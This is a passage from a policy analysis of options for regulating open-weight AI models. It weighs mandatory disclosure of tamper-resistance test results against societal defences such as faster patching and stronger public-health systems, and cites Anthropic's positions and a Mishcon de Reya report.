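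**Disclosure without a pass mark** would require developers to publish the attacker budget, the classes of tampering they tried and the scores of the altered copies, but would let them release the model whatever the result. Anthropic supports mandatory disclosure. When it endorsed California's SB 53, it argued that developers should also have to give more detail about their tests, and elsewhere it describes transparency as a low-cost way to build evidence and encourage competition on safety.

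Disclosure doesn't directly change any factor in the formula, so it works only if customers, investors or developers respond to the results. Companies that fine-tune models for legitimate purposes might well choose ones that keep their safeguards. Attackers could use the same scores to choose the easiest target, though they can already find this out cheaply for themselves. Disclosure would be the better choice if poor results led developers to delay or change their models. There would be evidence for requiring a pass mark if developers regularly released dangerous models and published their poor scores.

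**Defences in society.** Faster software repairs, better-protected hospitals and stronger public-health systems reduce s, the share of attacks that get through. If s fell from 5% to 4% in the example, the harm would fall by $20 million whichever models the attackers used. This is the only option here that also works against weights already in circulation. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

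*Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that lasting cybersecurity requires systems that stay secure even when attackers have capable AI. It compares this to cryptography, where engineers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. Gottheimer has also urged the US government to give its cybersecurity agency, CISA, enough staff and money to help protect water systems, hospitals and local governments.

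In cybersecurity, spending on defence would be better than a certificate if organisations learned to install patches faster than attackers could turn them into working exploits. In biology, defence spending would be better if authorities could detect an outbreak and distribute treatments before it spread widely. Amodei worries that they could not, and as long as he is right, keeping dangerous abilities out of published models is worth more in biology than in fields where defenders can catch up.
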